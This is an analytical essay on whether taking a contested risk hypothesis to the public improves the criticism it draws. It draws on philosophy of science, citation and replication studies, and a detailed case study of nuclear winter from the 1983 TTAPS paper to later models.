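# Does popularizing a contested risk hypothesis improve the criticism it receives?

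## What the question asks and how good criticism can be recognized

A researcher who believes in an unproven danger must decide whom to tell first. They can argue the claim among specialists, in journals and at conferences, and go to the public only if it survives criticism. Or they can go to newspapers, publishers and broadcasters at once, because the harm may come before specialists have finished debating the claim. Scientists and writers have faced this choice over nuclear winter (the idea that smoke from burning cities would chill the planet), global warming, dietary fat, teenagers' use of social media and advanced artificial intelligence.

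A risk hypothesis is a claim that something causes, or will cause, serious harm, made before the evidence has settled the matter. Popularizing it means deliberately taking it to a general audience through the press, books, broadcasts or campaigns. This changes who replies to the claim and how, although most arguments about popularization concern whether the audience ends up informed or merely frightened. A larger audience might lead to tests, new data and the discovery of errors, to partisan and careless replies, or to both.

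Rigorous criticism addresses the claim actually made and contributes a test, new data, an identified error or a valid counter-argument. The critic need not be courteous or turn out to be right. Similarly, the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the gravest offence in debate was to suppress facts or misstate the opposing opinion, and he thought people mostly did this in good faith.

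### Five questions for any case

Anyone judging a criticism, and the part that publicity played in it, can ask five things:

1. Does the criticism address the claim actually made? A risk hypothesis usually circulates in several versions, from a technical paper down to a headline, and a critic can demolish the headline without touching the paper.
2. Does it bring data, analysis or a found error? Remarks about the proponents' motives bring none of these.
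3. Could it have come out the other way? A test counts for little if its designer had already arranged the answer.
4. Was there uptake, meaning a change that proponents or the field made because of the criticism? A withdrawn figure or a lowered estimate would qualify.
5. Did publicity cause the criticism, or merely precede it?

A case in Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, shows why it matters whether a test could have gone the other way. In 2001 a researcher working for industry fed ladybugs on corn genetically modified to contain a toxin against root worms. After eight days nearly all the ladybugs that ate it had died. In a later experiment the researcher stopped recording after seven days and pronounced the corn safe for ladybugs. That experiment produced data, and it addressed the right claim, but it had little chance of finding the harm. Research that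 could have shown a risk hypothesis to be wrong, whatever it found, is disconfirming work. It counts as such even when it ends up supporting the danger, and a study with a built-in acquittal doesn't count at all. (Proponents can rig a test too, of course, by building a study that can only find harm.)

Uptake is harder to interpret, since proponents can ignore a sound objection or concede to a bad one because they are tired of arguing. Some philosophers have wanted to use uptake, together with shared standards, to decide which dissenters deserve a hearing. Intemann and de Melo-Martín (2014), in *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?*, argue that both tests fail. Miller raises the practical difficulty that somebody has to judge whether the dissenters are evading the replies or still have genuine concerns. It seems safer to treat uptake as evidence of a criticism's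 influence than of its quality.

The questions deliberately leave out who profits from a criticism. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, proposed conditions for identifying dissent that harms knowledge. These include that the dissenting research breaks accepted standards and that it favours producers at the public's expense. The tobacco industry's long denial that smoking causes cancer fits these conditions well. But as Miller recounts, opponents of the proposal pointed to the denial that HIV causes AIDS, a clear case of bad dissent that runs against the interests of the companies that sell the treatments. Motive is a reason to check a criticism more carefully, but it doesn't show whether the criticism is good.

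### Best, typical and visible criticism

The question of whether criticism improved has at least three answers, because publicity can change the quality of the best, the typical and the most visible criticism in different directions.

Suppose a risk hypothesis has 10 critics, all specialists, of whom 2 are rigorous. After its author writes a bestseller, it has 1,000 critics, of whom 20 are rigorous. Typical criticism, meaning the average piece, is now much worse, because the rigorous share has fallen from 20 percent to 2 percent. But the best criticism, meaning the strongest piece, has probably improved. Suppose the hypothesis contains a serious mistake and each rigorous critic, working independently, has a one-in-ten chance of spotting it. The probability that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent, with 2 rigorous critics and 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent, with 20. People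 who say publicity ruined this debate and people who say it rescued the debate could therefore both be right.

Visible criticism is the criticism that most people encounter. A reader who encountered five of the original ten critics at random had a 78 percent chance of finding at least one rigorous critic. With five of the thousand, the chance is about 10 percent. But readers don't encounter critics at random. If an editor always printed one of the twenty rigorous critics, visible criticism would be excellent even while the average stayed poor. An editor who preferred celebrities could print none of the twenty.

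The proponents have a similar problem. When there were ten critics, they could read all ten, including the two rigorous ones. If they now have time for only fifty of the thousand replies, chosen at random, they can expect to read one of the twenty rigorous ones. Unless somebody sorts the replies, they may read less good criticism than before, even though there is ten times as much of it.

The calculations also overstate the benefit of publicity by treating the twenty rigorous critics as independent. If all twenty learned the subject from the same textbooks, they may all miss the same mistake.

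### Why a wider audience might help

Mill's case for open contest starts from a low opinion of human judgment. On any matter that isn't self-evident, he thought, ninety-nine people are incapable of judging for every one who is capable, and even that one is only comparatively good at it. But people can correct their errors through experience, with the help of discussion to show what the experience means. So even our best-founded beliefs rest only on "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded."

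Mill was arguing against censorship, and his argument needs a further step to support a press campaign. Anyone can already challenge a paper in a technical journal. But an invitation to criticize means little if hardly anyone receives it, and Mill adds that facts and arguments must come before the mind to have any effect on it. If only one person in a hundred is a capable judge, as he estimates, finding good critics takes a large audience, but most of that audience will be unable to judge the hypothesis well.

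In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, the philosopher of science Helen Longino argues that a field should be open to critics from other communities because its own members tend to miss the assumptions they all share. Data count as evidence for or against a hypothesis only given background assumptions. For example, a correlation between a hormone and a behaviour is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only if one assumes that hormones regulate such processes and do not simply accompany them. Critics within the field catch assumptions peculiar to one member, but shared assumptions may even become more entrenched because they seem to have survived so much scrutiny.

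A young risk hypothesis seems especially prone to this fault. Its specialists may be few, and some of them presumably entered the field because they already found the danger plausible. A statistician or engineer who first hears the claim on the radio doesn't share that history. In long controversies, even people with no formal training can acquire considerable expertise in the relevant science, according to *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017), a report from the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States.

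Publicity may also help get tests funded. A long trial or a large simulation costs more than most doubters can afford, and a funding agency has more reason to spend the money once legislators and voters are asking about the danger. The National Academies hold that healthy public debate can strengthen science by creating a push for better forms of evidence, but their report gives no estimate of how often this happens.

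### Why a wider audience might hurt

A claim discussed only in seminars threatens nobody's income, but once it seems likely to produce a law, corporations, advocacy groups and officials have reasons to reply that have little to do with whether it is true. Some of them will pay for the replies, as in the organized campaigns to cast doubt on global warming. Publicity also helps these critics, because a proponent who builds a large audience for a risk hypothesis builds one for its worst critics too. *On epistemically detrimental dissent*, a reply to Biddle and Leuschner, attributes the damage done by bad dissent to two factors that are always present, skewed science and effective public dissemination.

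People's answers to factual questions can reflect group loyalty rather than knowledge. In a 2012 survey that the National Academies describe, half the sample was asked whether human beings developed from earlier species of animals, and 48 percent said this was true. The other half got the same question with the words "according to the theory of evolution" added at the start, and 74 percent said it was true. Many of those who rejected the plain statement evidently knew the science and were expressing a commitment. Critics of a politically charged risk hypothesis can do the same, and we then learn more from their objections about their allegiances than about the hypothesis.

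Mill concedes in *On Liberty* that free discussion often makes sectarianism worse, since partisans reject a truth all the more violently when an opponent proclaims it. He argues that the collision of opinions instead benefits "the calmer and more disinterested bystander." On this view, the value of open contest depends on how many such bystanders there are. Polarization, the sorting of opinion on a factual question by political or group loyalty, reduces their number.

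Simplification does harm that is harder to notice. A technical claim might give a range of outcomes under stated conditions, while the popular version gives only the worst outcome and drops the conditions. Critics who know only the popular version refute it, often correctly, but leave the technical claim untested. First impressions are also hard to change. The National Academies cite an experiment on people who had never heard of carbon capture and storage, a method of trapping carbon dioxide and burying it. Uninformative arguments for or against the technology changed their feelings about it, and the change persisted after they read balanced material.

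Proponents who face daily attacks in bad faith may also start to treat every objection as an attack, and may stop airing their own doubts for fear that opponents will quote them. *Epistemic corruption and manufactured doubt*, an essay on climate science, argues that some criticism creates conditions in which the people working under it are likely to develop intellectual vices. If that is right, a large amount of bad criticism can make proponents less likely to accept good criticism, even when it is easy to find.

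A more surprising worry comes from mathematical models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) describes how the philosopher Kevin Zollman compared model scientific communities with different patterns of communication. Communities in which each member heard only from two neighbours settled on the true hypothesis more often than communities in which everyone heard from everyone, though they took longer. With sparse contact, a rival idea can survive long enough to get a fair trial. On this reasoning, early publicity could do harm by telling all the specialists the same thing at once. However, later modellers found that the effect disappears when the community has more members, or when the gap between the rival hypotheses is larger. The worry therefore applies to a dozen researchers much more than to a national debate.

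### Who settles a dispute

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) use the term "core set" for the scientists whose experiments or theories bear directly on a controversy, and they put its usual size at perhaps a dozen people or half a dozen groups. They argue that in highly specialized sciences, only the core set can legitimately settle the matter. One reason is that judging a test takes skill that nobody can fully write down. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, Collins points out that a failed replication (a repeat of a study with new data to check its result) refutes the original only if the second team did the work properly, which people can dispute indefinitely.

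On this account, outsiders tend to be too certain. Members of the core set hear counter-arguments all the time and are slow to reach certainty. Everyone else learns of the dispute through journals, colleagues and the media, which condense it. Certainty therefore grows with distance from the work, which Collins and Evans sum up as "distance lends enchantment." They see a particular danger in exposing a science to the public early. People used to finished science expect experts to agree, and when they find roughly evenly matched experts quarrelling, they conclude that their own opinion is as good as anyone's.

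This looks like a flat contradiction of Longino, who wants outsiders let in. It is less of one than it seems. Collins and Evans draw their line around expertise and do not care about certificates: a person without a degree whose experience bears on the problem belongs in the technical argument, while an eminent scientist from an unrelated field counts as a member of the public. Longino, for her part, does not ask that everybody have an equal say about everything. In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* she sets out four conditions that a community must meet if criticism is to change its beliefs for the better:

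- There are publicly recognized venues for criticizing evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning.
- The community takes criticism up. Tolerating dissent is not enough, and beliefs must actually change over time in response to it.
- Critics and defenders can appeal to publicly recognized standards, which are themselves open to criticism.
- Intellectual authority is equal, in the sense that no relevant perspective loses out through political or economic power.

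Longino later renamed the last condition "tempered equality". Under this condition, every perspective is initially entitled to a hearing, but its holders can lose equal standing if they don't engage with criticism or respond to it.

Popularization creates more venues for criticism, but its effect on Longino's other three conditions is much less clear. A television debate has no agreed standard of evidence and no procedure that requires the loser to revise anything, and a large advertising budget buys authority there that it would not buy in a seminar. Criticism comes much closer to meeting Longino's conditions when an outside specialist reads the popular book and writes a technical reply that the core set has to answer. The effect of popularization therefore depends largely on whether the critics it attracts end up in venues where standards are public and somebody is obliged to respond.

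### The missing comparison

If a famous risk hypothesis has attracted a lot of rigorous criticism, its fame may not be the cause. Even before the press covers them, claims that become popular tend to be more important and more novel than obscure ones, and more depends on whether they are true. Those features also attract specialists.

A made-up case shows how far this can mislead. A publicized claim receives 12 rigorous criticisms and an obscure one receives 2, so publicity appears to be worth 10. But suppose the publicized claim was so striking that it would have received 8 in the journals alone. Then publicity added 4, and the other 6 were a head start:

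observed gap (10) = effect of publicity (4) + head start (6)

Nobody can observe the number 8, because it depends on the criticisms the same claim would have received if it had stayed among specialists.

The comparison can also be biased against publicity. If journalists prefer surprising claims, and surprising claims more often rest on weak evidence, then publicized claims will draw more refutations because they contain more mistakes. Causation can also run the other way, since a bitter quarrel among experts can attract news coverage. Comparing the same claim before and after it was publicized removes some of these differences, but data and instruments may have improved over that time anyway. Harms are at least as hard to attribute to publicity as benefits. A finding that implies restrictions on an industry would probably provoke that industry even without a bestseller about it.

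Public controversies over science "offer few neat comparisons," according to the National Academies, and most of what researchers know about them comes from historical records, case studies and other descriptive work. Occasionally an accident provides a comparison, as when a strike at the New York Times interrupted the paper's coverage of research without affecting the research itself. More often the best evidence comes from dates and documents. For example, publicity probably prompted a critic's decisive test if the grant application cites a magazine article about the hypothesis, but not if the critic began the test before the publicity started.

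## Published papers: does attention bring scrutiny?

Nobody can observe how much criticism a famous claim would have received if it had stayed obscure, but researchers can compare scientific papers that got publicity with similar papers that didn't. There are millions of papers, and databases record which ones newspapers covered, how often other scientists cited them and, in some journals, who formally objected. Few of these papers state a risk hypothesis, and most of the publicized ones got attention because a journalist chose them, not because an author campaigned for it. Still, researchers can count citations and objections across many papers, which they can't do with the history of a single controversy.

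### Publicity and what scientists read

Publicity can bring in expert critics only if it changes what experts read. In a 1991 paper, the sociologist David Phillips and colleagues tested whether newspaper coverage does this for medical researchers. They compared 1979 New England Journal of Medicine articles that the New York Times reported with articles of the same category, in the same issues, that the Times did not report. According to UC San Diego's *Latest UCSD research shows importance of lay press* (1991), the reported articles received 73 percent more citations (references in later scientific papers) in their first year. They stayed ahead in each of the ten years the researchers followed.

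This gap could simply mean that Times journalists are good at spotting important research. A strike made it possible to check, because from August to November 1978 the Times produced a reduced edition for the record but sold no copies. Its journalists still picked out medical articles, but the public never saw their coverage. If the choice of articles explained the gap, the ones picked during the strike should have had a citation lead too. Dunwoody, in *Research on Reporting*, recounts that they received no more citations than the articles the Times ignored. The estimated citation lead that newsworthy papers have without publicity is therefore roughly zero.

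Phillips and colleagues also checked whether a few heavily cited papers had produced the result, and it held when they reduced the influence of extreme cases. When they counted only citations in five leading journals, the gap grew to 92.7 percent, so the effect wasn't limited to citations by marginal authors.

The strike lasted only about twelve weeks, or a dozen issues of a weekly journal, and a modest head start could easily go unnoticed in so few articles. Other media also follow the Times in choosing stories, so the effect may come from all the resulting coverage rather than from the Times alone. The bigger limitation for the question of criticism is that the researchers counted citations, and a citation may build on a finding, mention it in passing or attack it. Their result shows that publicity made medical researchers notice an article, but not that anybody checked it.

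Fanelli (2012), in *Any publicity is better than none*, separated publicity from importance in another way, by comparing British and Italian newspaper coverage of papers from the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS), a leading American journal that covers every field. Newspapers in the two countries chose similar kinds of research, so if coverage were only a mark of quality, covered papers should have had a similar citation lead in both. Papers covered by the British press had around 63 percent more citations than papers that none of the newspapers covered. For the Italian press the difference was 16 percent, which could easily be chance. Italian coverage did raise the share of citations that came from Italian authors, which is hard to explain by a paper's quality. However, Fanelli couldn't track radio, television or other newspapers, and like Phillips he counted only citations.

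Both results fit an episode from the 1970s that Dunwoody describes. After the Times reported a conference talk by the sociologist Laurel Richardson Walum, other sociologists were the largest group who wrote to ask for more information. Walum noted, a little ruefully, that the project was by no means her most important.

### Which papers draw formal criticism

*The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2024) examines 3,144 critical letters, short papers that a journal publishes to criticize another paper. The letters came from Nature, Science, PNAS and a group of physics journals that includes Physical Review Letters. For each criticized paper, the researchers counted citations in the first three years and ranked the paper against others in the same journal.

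If critics chose papers at random, the criticized papers would average the 50th percentile. They averaged the 67.7th in PNAS and slightly lower in Nature and Science, but only the 54.2nd in Physical Review Letters, hardly above chance. Critics evidently favored well-known papers in the general journals, and did so much less in the specialist physics journal.

Even in PNAS, famous papers are more likely than others to draw a critical letter, but most never get one. The analysis covered 513 critical letters and 69,515 articles there, or one letter for every 135 articles. A model that predicted letters from a paper's early citations and year of publication scored 0.18 in PNAS and 0.03 in Physical Review Letters, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction.

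PNAS accepts letters only within six months of the original paper, so the three-year count also includes citations that came after the letter. The criticism could therefore have increased the paper's citations, but that seems unlikely, because Chen and colleagues found no sign that letters raise later citations in the general journals.

In an analysis they call exploratory, Chen and colleagues found that papers that received letters were more likely than papers with similar citation counts to have at least one tweet or news story, and were over-represented among the most tweeted papers. They offer two explanations. Media attention may bring in a larger and more critical readership, or provocative topics may attract journalists and critics separately, in which case the press coverage adds nothing. Only the first would give a proponent a reason to seek publicity, but the data aren't enough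 to tell which is right, or whether the coverage came before the letters.

They are less neutral about citations. They think well-cited papers most likely draw letters because each extra reader might find a problem. Another possibility is that editors prefer to print letters about famous papers. They argue against this explanation by pointing out that the pattern recurs in journals with different editors and policies. That is some evidence, but editors everywhere may share this preference, and nobody has data on the letters they rejected.

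Research on retractions has the same ambiguity. *Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers* (Peng, Romero and Horvát, 2022) compared 3,851 retracted papers with 19,255 unretracted ones from the same journals, with similar publication dates, numbers of authors and author reputations. In the months after publication, before their retraction, the retracted papers got more attention on social media, in the news, on blogs and in reference works such as Wikipedia. Perhaps this attention brought scrutiny that led to the retractions. But exaggerated or mistaken results also tend to be more exciting than sound ones, so the flaws may have attracted the attention.

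A famous finding may also go untested for years. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* identified 89 highly cited clinical studies that met its criteria, and only 24 of them had a suitable replication. That is a low share if attention is supposed to guide what gets tested, and there is some reason to use it that way. Nearly 40 percent of psychology articles receive five or fewer citations in their first three years, according to *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, and checking them all would mean spending a lot of money on findings that hardly anyone uses. The simulated scientists in that paper mostly replicate findings whose citations would put them in the top tenth. Real clinical researchers seem to have been less diligent about testing highly cited findings.

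### The quality of the criticism

A letter in Nature has passed an editor and often reviewers, and its authors have had to fit a tight word limit. One would expect such letters to be better than most criticism. To find out how good they were, one member of Chen's team read 214 of them from the three general journals. A letter counted as valid if it raised doubt about at least one factual claim in the target paper. By this test 90 percent of the Nature letters and 95 percent of the Science letters were valid. (For PNAS the paper gives 65, 73 and 75 percent in different places.)

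The reader also noted whether each letter brought new evidence, such as a fresh analysis, new data or a partial replication. In Nature and Science, 68 percent did. One rigorous letter re-ran a published analysis of how well measures against COVID-19 had worked and showed that the answer depended heavily on the model's settings. A letter about an AI system for breast cancer screening failed the validity test because it objected to the developers withholding their code and data but did not dispute their results. That seems a little harsh, since nobody can check a result without the materials, but the test does separate criticism of a claim from criticism of conduct.

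In PNAS, only 38 percent of letters brought new evidence. PNAS is also the journal where citations best predicted which papers would get letters, but three journals are far too few to support the idea that fame attracts lazier critics. The six-month deadline is a simpler explanation, because it leaves little time to collect data.

Twitter (now X) gives a better idea of what people say when no editor screens it. Peng and colleagues asked whether people there had doubted papers that were later retracted before the journals did. They built a list of 76 words that tend to appear in sceptical tweets, which caught about nine in ten of the critical tweets in a test sample. They applied it to 42,766 tweets sent before retraction, about both the retracted papers and the papers they were matched with. Three people then read each of the 7,036 tweets it picked out. They agreed that 720 were critical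 and disagreed about another 835. The typical tweet about a paper just shares it. Even if all the disputed tweets were critical, and even allowing for those the word list missed, only about 4 percent of the tweets expressed any criticism.

The doomed papers received a higher proportion of critical tweets than their matches, most clearly five to six months after publication. Peer reviewers had approved all of these papers, so some people on Twitter seem to have noticed something that the reviewers missed. But much of what they wrote would fall short of rigorous criticism, since the definition of a critical tweet included expressions of confusion and disbelief. The doomed papers also had more tweets than their matches after Peng and colleagues removed the critical ones from both groups, so criticism doesn't account for all of the extra attention.

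The study started from papers already known to be bad, so its result doesn't justify using critical tweets as a warning sign. Suppose that journals retract one paper in a thousand, and that critical tweets reach 20 percent of those papers but only 5 percent of the rest. Among 100,000 papers, critical tweets would reach 20 of the 100 papers later retracted and 4,995 of the others. Someone who investigated every paper with a critical tweet would look at about 250 for each one that was retracted. Proponents of a publicized risk hypothesis face a similar problem when they sort through the replies.

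### Whether publicized findings are weaker to begin with

Publicized claims may draw more refutations simply because journalists favour weak findings, and there is some evidence that journalists do this. Youyou, Yang and Uzzi (2023), in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers over the past two decades*, used a machine-learning model to estimate how likely each of 14,126 papers was to replicate. Papers with more media attention had lower estimated replicability.

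The sample is large, but nobody repeated those 14,126 studies. The model predicts how replications would turn out, and its errors may not be random. If it underestimates how well a certain kind of paper would replicate, and journalists favor that kind, papers that get more media attention will look weaker even where their findings are sound.

Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers*, used later research instead of predictions. Their subject is also closer to risk hypotheses, because every study they examined linked a risk factor, such as smoking or a gene, to a disease. They checked each of 4,723 studies against a meta-analysis, which pools the results of all the available studies on a question. Newspapers had covered 156 of the studies, and the meta-analyses confirmed just under half of those.

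The failures were more common among first reports. Excluding studies of lifestyle, Dumas-Mallet and colleagues found that later research confirmed 16 of the 48 studies covered by the press that were the first to report a link, compared with 29 of the 45 that came afterwards. A first report is news, but its claim has also had the least testing. On these figures, a person who takes a risk hypothesis to the press as soon as it appears is publicizing a claim that has about a one-in-three chance of holding up.

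Scientists' own attention may have the same bias, although the evidence for this is disputed. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) examined 80 papers that three large replication projects had retested, half of which had failed to replicate. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. Experts had bet on the outcomes before the projects reported, and the papers they bet against also had more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that editors and reviewers lower their standards when a result is interesting, though they say their data can't establish a cause.

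The paper states that replicable papers "are cited 153 times less", meaning 153 fewer times. UC San Diego's press release, *A New Replication Crisis*, kept the wording, and Horizons' *Non-replicable work is gaining more citations* (2021) changed the figure to "over 150 times more often". Taken literally, the Horizons figure would mean that if a replicable paper had 100 citations, a comparable nonreplicable one would have more than 15,000.

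The evidence for the actual gap is weaker than the headlines suggested. Arslan and Eleftheriadou, in *Revised*, had already examined about a hundred studies from the psychology project alone and found no link between replication and citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used only the 41 psychology papers on which experts had placed bets. They report that their overall result holds with the larger set, but concede that in psychology alone the gap is small and not statistically significant. Their case therefore depends heavily on 39 papers from economics journals, Nature and Science.

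The link between failed replication and higher citations also depends on how one defines failure. The researchers counted a replication as successful if it reached the usual threshold of statistical significance, so two almost identical results could fall on opposite sides of the line. When they instead compared the size of the repeated effect with the original, the link weakened and only just missed significance. In at least one field, the link is reversed. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found that papers from 2013 to 2020 with reproducible models received roughly 30 percent more citations.

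At most, we can conclude that newspapers often report claims before later research has confirmed them. Whether scientists' citations also favour weak findings probably varies by field. Either way, a high number of refutations is poor evidence that publicity improved the criticism, because some of those claims were easy to refute.

### Whether anyone notices the criticism

Chen and colleagues matched each criticized paper with an uncriticized one in the same field, with a similar date and a similar number of citations when the critical letter appeared. Over the next three years, citations to the two grew at about the same rate. Criticized papers gained citations very slightly faster in a group of smaller physics journals, but that result was too weak to hold up under a stricter test. Researchers whose papers were criticized went on to publish as much as their peers, and with as much influence.

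In the general journals, only about 10 percent of later citations to a criticized paper came with a citation to the letter criticizing it, and in the physics journals about 15 percent. One would expect scientists who had read the letter and were unmoved to at least mention it, so most may not have read it. Those who did cite both tended to work on closely related subjects. Scientists working on less related subjects, who depend most on someone else having checked the work, apparently knew the claim but not the objection.

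Citations are a crude measure of uptake, because a scientist can cite a criticized paper while quietly using the corrected number, and its authors can abandon a method without telling anybody. But failed replications often go unmentioned too, though one might expect them to be harder to ignore than a letter. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that only 12 percent of later papers citing the failed findings acknowledged the failure. They also found that the citation gap between papers that failed to replicate and papers that replicated did not change after the replications came out.

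Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, reached a more hopeful result with a larger sample. They followed 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate and compared each paper's citations after the failure with the trend before it. They estimated a 14 percent loss, from about 24 citations a year to 21, and the loss grew over time. That growth may explain much of the conflict with Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, whose counts stopped in 2019, barely a year after the replications of papers from Nature and Science appeared. But psychologists were growing more suspicious of older work in general, and Clark and colleagues can't rule out that this caused some of the decline. Even if the failed replications caused the whole decline, 14 percent is a small loss for a finding that failed a direct test.

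Corrections reach few people outside science, and they come late. Peng and colleagues found that 94 percent of retracted papers had no online mentions in the month before retraction, so most retractions had almost no attention left to reduce.

Newspapers did no better with the studies of disease risks, running 234 articles on 35 first reports that later research failed to confirm. Dumas-Mallet and colleagues found only four articles that covered a later negative result and mentioned that it refuted the original claim. Anyone who takes a risk hypothesis to the newspapers can reasonably hope that more experts will read it and one will find its mistakes. If that happens, the newspapers probably won't report it, so the proponents will have to tell the public themselves.

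## Nuclear winter from 1983 to the present

Unlike most scientists whose papers are publicized, those behind nuclear winter sought publicity themselves, and one of them, the astronomer Carl Sagan, was already famous for the television series *Cosmos*. Their claim was also unusually hard to test. Testing all of it would require a nuclear war, so critics had to test its parts. Dated documents survive for much of this work, and we can often tell from them whether a criticism began before or after the publicity.

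### From burning cities to failed harvests

*Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) breaks the hypothesis into steps. Nuclear explosions set fire to cities and oil stores. The fires give off smoke containing black soot, which absorbs sunlight strongly. Hot air carries the smoke upward, and rain washes some of it out on the way. Sunlight heats the remaining soot, which makes it rise further. Soot that reaches the stratosphere is above the weather, so rain hardly removes it, and winds spread it around the globe. The ground then gets less sunlight and cools, rainfall declines, and crops fail, even in countries that were not bombed.

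The chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to the smoke in 1982, in the Swedish journal Ambio, but didn't estimate how much it would cool the planet. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan did so in *Nuclear winter*, the 1983 Science paper usually known by their initials, TTAPS. They calculated the smoke from each fire by multiplying four quantities:

smoke = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × share emitted as smoke

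Errors in these quantities multiply too. If each of the four is twice too high, the estimate contains sixteen times too much smoke.

Direct sunlight also falls roughly exponentially as smoke increases. The share that gets through is about e^(−τ), where τ, the optical depth, rises with the amount of smoke overhead. At an optical depth of 4, about 2 percent gets through. With a quarter as much smoke, about 37 percent does. A moderate error in the estimated amount of smoke can therefore change the prediction from a dull day to darkness at noon.

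The main TTAPS scenario was a war of 5,000 megatons (a megaton is the explosive power of a million tons of TNT), with a fifth of that power used on urban or industrial targets. According to Reason's *Nuclear Winter*, a hostile but detailed magazine article from 1985, the average land temperature in the model was −23°C after three weeks and stayed below freezing for three months. A war of only 100 megatons, all exploded over cities, produced two months of frost. The smaller war had such a large effect with a fiftieth of the explosive power because the larger one had only about twice as many explosions over cities, and because TTAPS assumed twice as much fuel in the smaller war and more smoke from burning it.

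The TTAPS model was one-dimensional, meaning that conditions varied only with height. It had no winds or coastlines, and it spread all the smoke evenly over the hemisphere at the start. It also left out the heat that the oceans would give to the land. *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985), a report to Congress by the American defense secretary, called this omission a critical deficiency. It added that the TTAPS team had acknowledged the omission and had said the oceans would reduce the cooling.

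### The order of release

The claim reached different audiences in this order:

- **March 1983.** The TTAPS authors began circulating a long draft privately.
- **April 1983.** Nearly 100 scientists discussed the work at a closed meeting. In the same month, the organizers of a planned public conference hired a public-relations agency, Porter & Novelli.
- **August 15, 1983.** Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, finished an internal study of the same question.
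- **October 30, 1983.** Sagan's article appeared in Parade, a Sunday newspaper supplement that went to more than 10 million Americans.
- **October 31, 1983.** The public conference opened in Washington, where Sagan addressed scientists and reporters. Fellman, in *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*, recalls Sagan wishing that it were only a Halloween ghost story.
- **December 23, 1983.** Science published the TTAPS paper.

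The public therefore heard the conclusion 54 days before most scientists could read the paper, but some specialists had already had a draft for about seven months. Reason was right that the publicity campaign started before the study was published, but wrong that it started before the study circulated.

Publishing the technical paper in the ordinary way was also risky, because three of its authors worked at a NASA research center whose director was afraid of antagonizing the Reagan administration. According to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, the director dropped his objections only after Sagan intervened. So Sagan's fame may have helped the paper get published at all.

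### What Parade's readers were not told

In his Parade article *Nuclear Winter* (1983), Sagan cautioned readers that nuclear war could be treated only theoretically, that the analysis might have left out something important, and that the effects might turn out more modest. But he also suggested that any further surprises would probably make things worse.

In Parade, Sagan didn't mention that the model was one-dimensional, or explain how this affected the temperatures. He told readers that land temperatures fell to −25°C everywhere except on narrow strips of coast. The abstract of the Science paper gave a range of −15 to −25°C and called the results "necessarily imprecise." In 1990, TTAPS described the original forecast as an average land cooling of 10 to 25 degrees, with a maximum of 30 to 35 degrees in continental interiors. Reaching −25°C from ordinary temperatures requires a drop of more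 than 30 degrees, so Parade had presented something like the worst case for continental interiors as the weather for nearly all land.

Sagan presented the 100-megaton war without its special assumptions about fuel and smoke. He also told readers that more than 100 scientists had scrutinized the results and that the remaining arguments were over details. The physicist Russell Seitz later interviewed people who had attended the April meeting, and most did not describe the reception as cordial or as a consensus. Seitz was looking for dissent and may have interviewed the people most willing to talk. But according to Seitz, Sagan refused to release a transcript, so readers could not check what was said at the meeting.

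### Replies that tested the claim

The obvious way to test TTAPS's one-dimensional result was with a three-dimensional model. Scouras and colleagues count eleven comprehensive studies during the Cold War, including TTAPS, by more than 25 researchers in the United States, the Soviet Union, Germany and Australia. Later modelers added winds, oceans, and feedbacks from snow and ice. Many found less drastic effects than TTAPS had, but most still found serious ones.

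Some corrections lowered the estimated danger. Uneven smoke, for example, lets through more light than even smoke. If smoke with an optical depth of 4 covers the whole sky, about 2 percent of direct sunlight gets through. If the same smoke gathers over half the sky, about 50 percent does, because the other half is clear. Other corrections raised the estimate. Weinberger reported that in the first three-dimensional simulations, rain removed a good deal of smoke as it spread, but sunlight lifted the remaining smoke and kept it aloft for longer. The simulations were a real test of the hypothesis because they could have raised or lowered the estimate.

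The Pentagon had an obvious interest in the result, yet Weinberger's report contained some of the most useful criticism. Two researchers working for the Defense Department had examined 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities, taking account of the vegetation and the season. They estimated that fires there would produce less smoke than TTAPS had assumed, ranging from 30 times less in July to almost 300 times less in January. This new analysis addressed the claim itself, although it didn't cover burning cities, which later turned out to matter most.

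In December 1984, a US National Research Council committee reported a "clear possibility" of severe effects over much of the northern temperate zone, unless one or more of the effects lay near the mild end of the uncertain range. *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* (1986) showed that published estimates of the smoke allowed for either minor or massive effects on climate. SCOPE, an international scientific committee on environmental problems, also examined the consequences for ecosystems and farming. Its later update supported the conclusion that the environmental effects could threaten most of the human population.

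The best-known scientific reply was *Nuclear winter reappraised* (1986), by Thompson and Schneider. Both worked at the National Center for Atmospheric Research and had helped build three-dimensional models of the problem. They judged that the original "global apocalyptic conclusions" now had a vanishingly low probability. They had refuted the deep freeze but had not shown that harvests would be safe. Seitz reports that Schneider had told a meeting that February to expect July temperatures above 50°F (10°C) in the middle of America, even after a war of 6,500 megatons. That is far milder than −25°C, but it is still perhaps 12 or 15 degrees colder than a normal July, which would probably ruin much of the corn crop.

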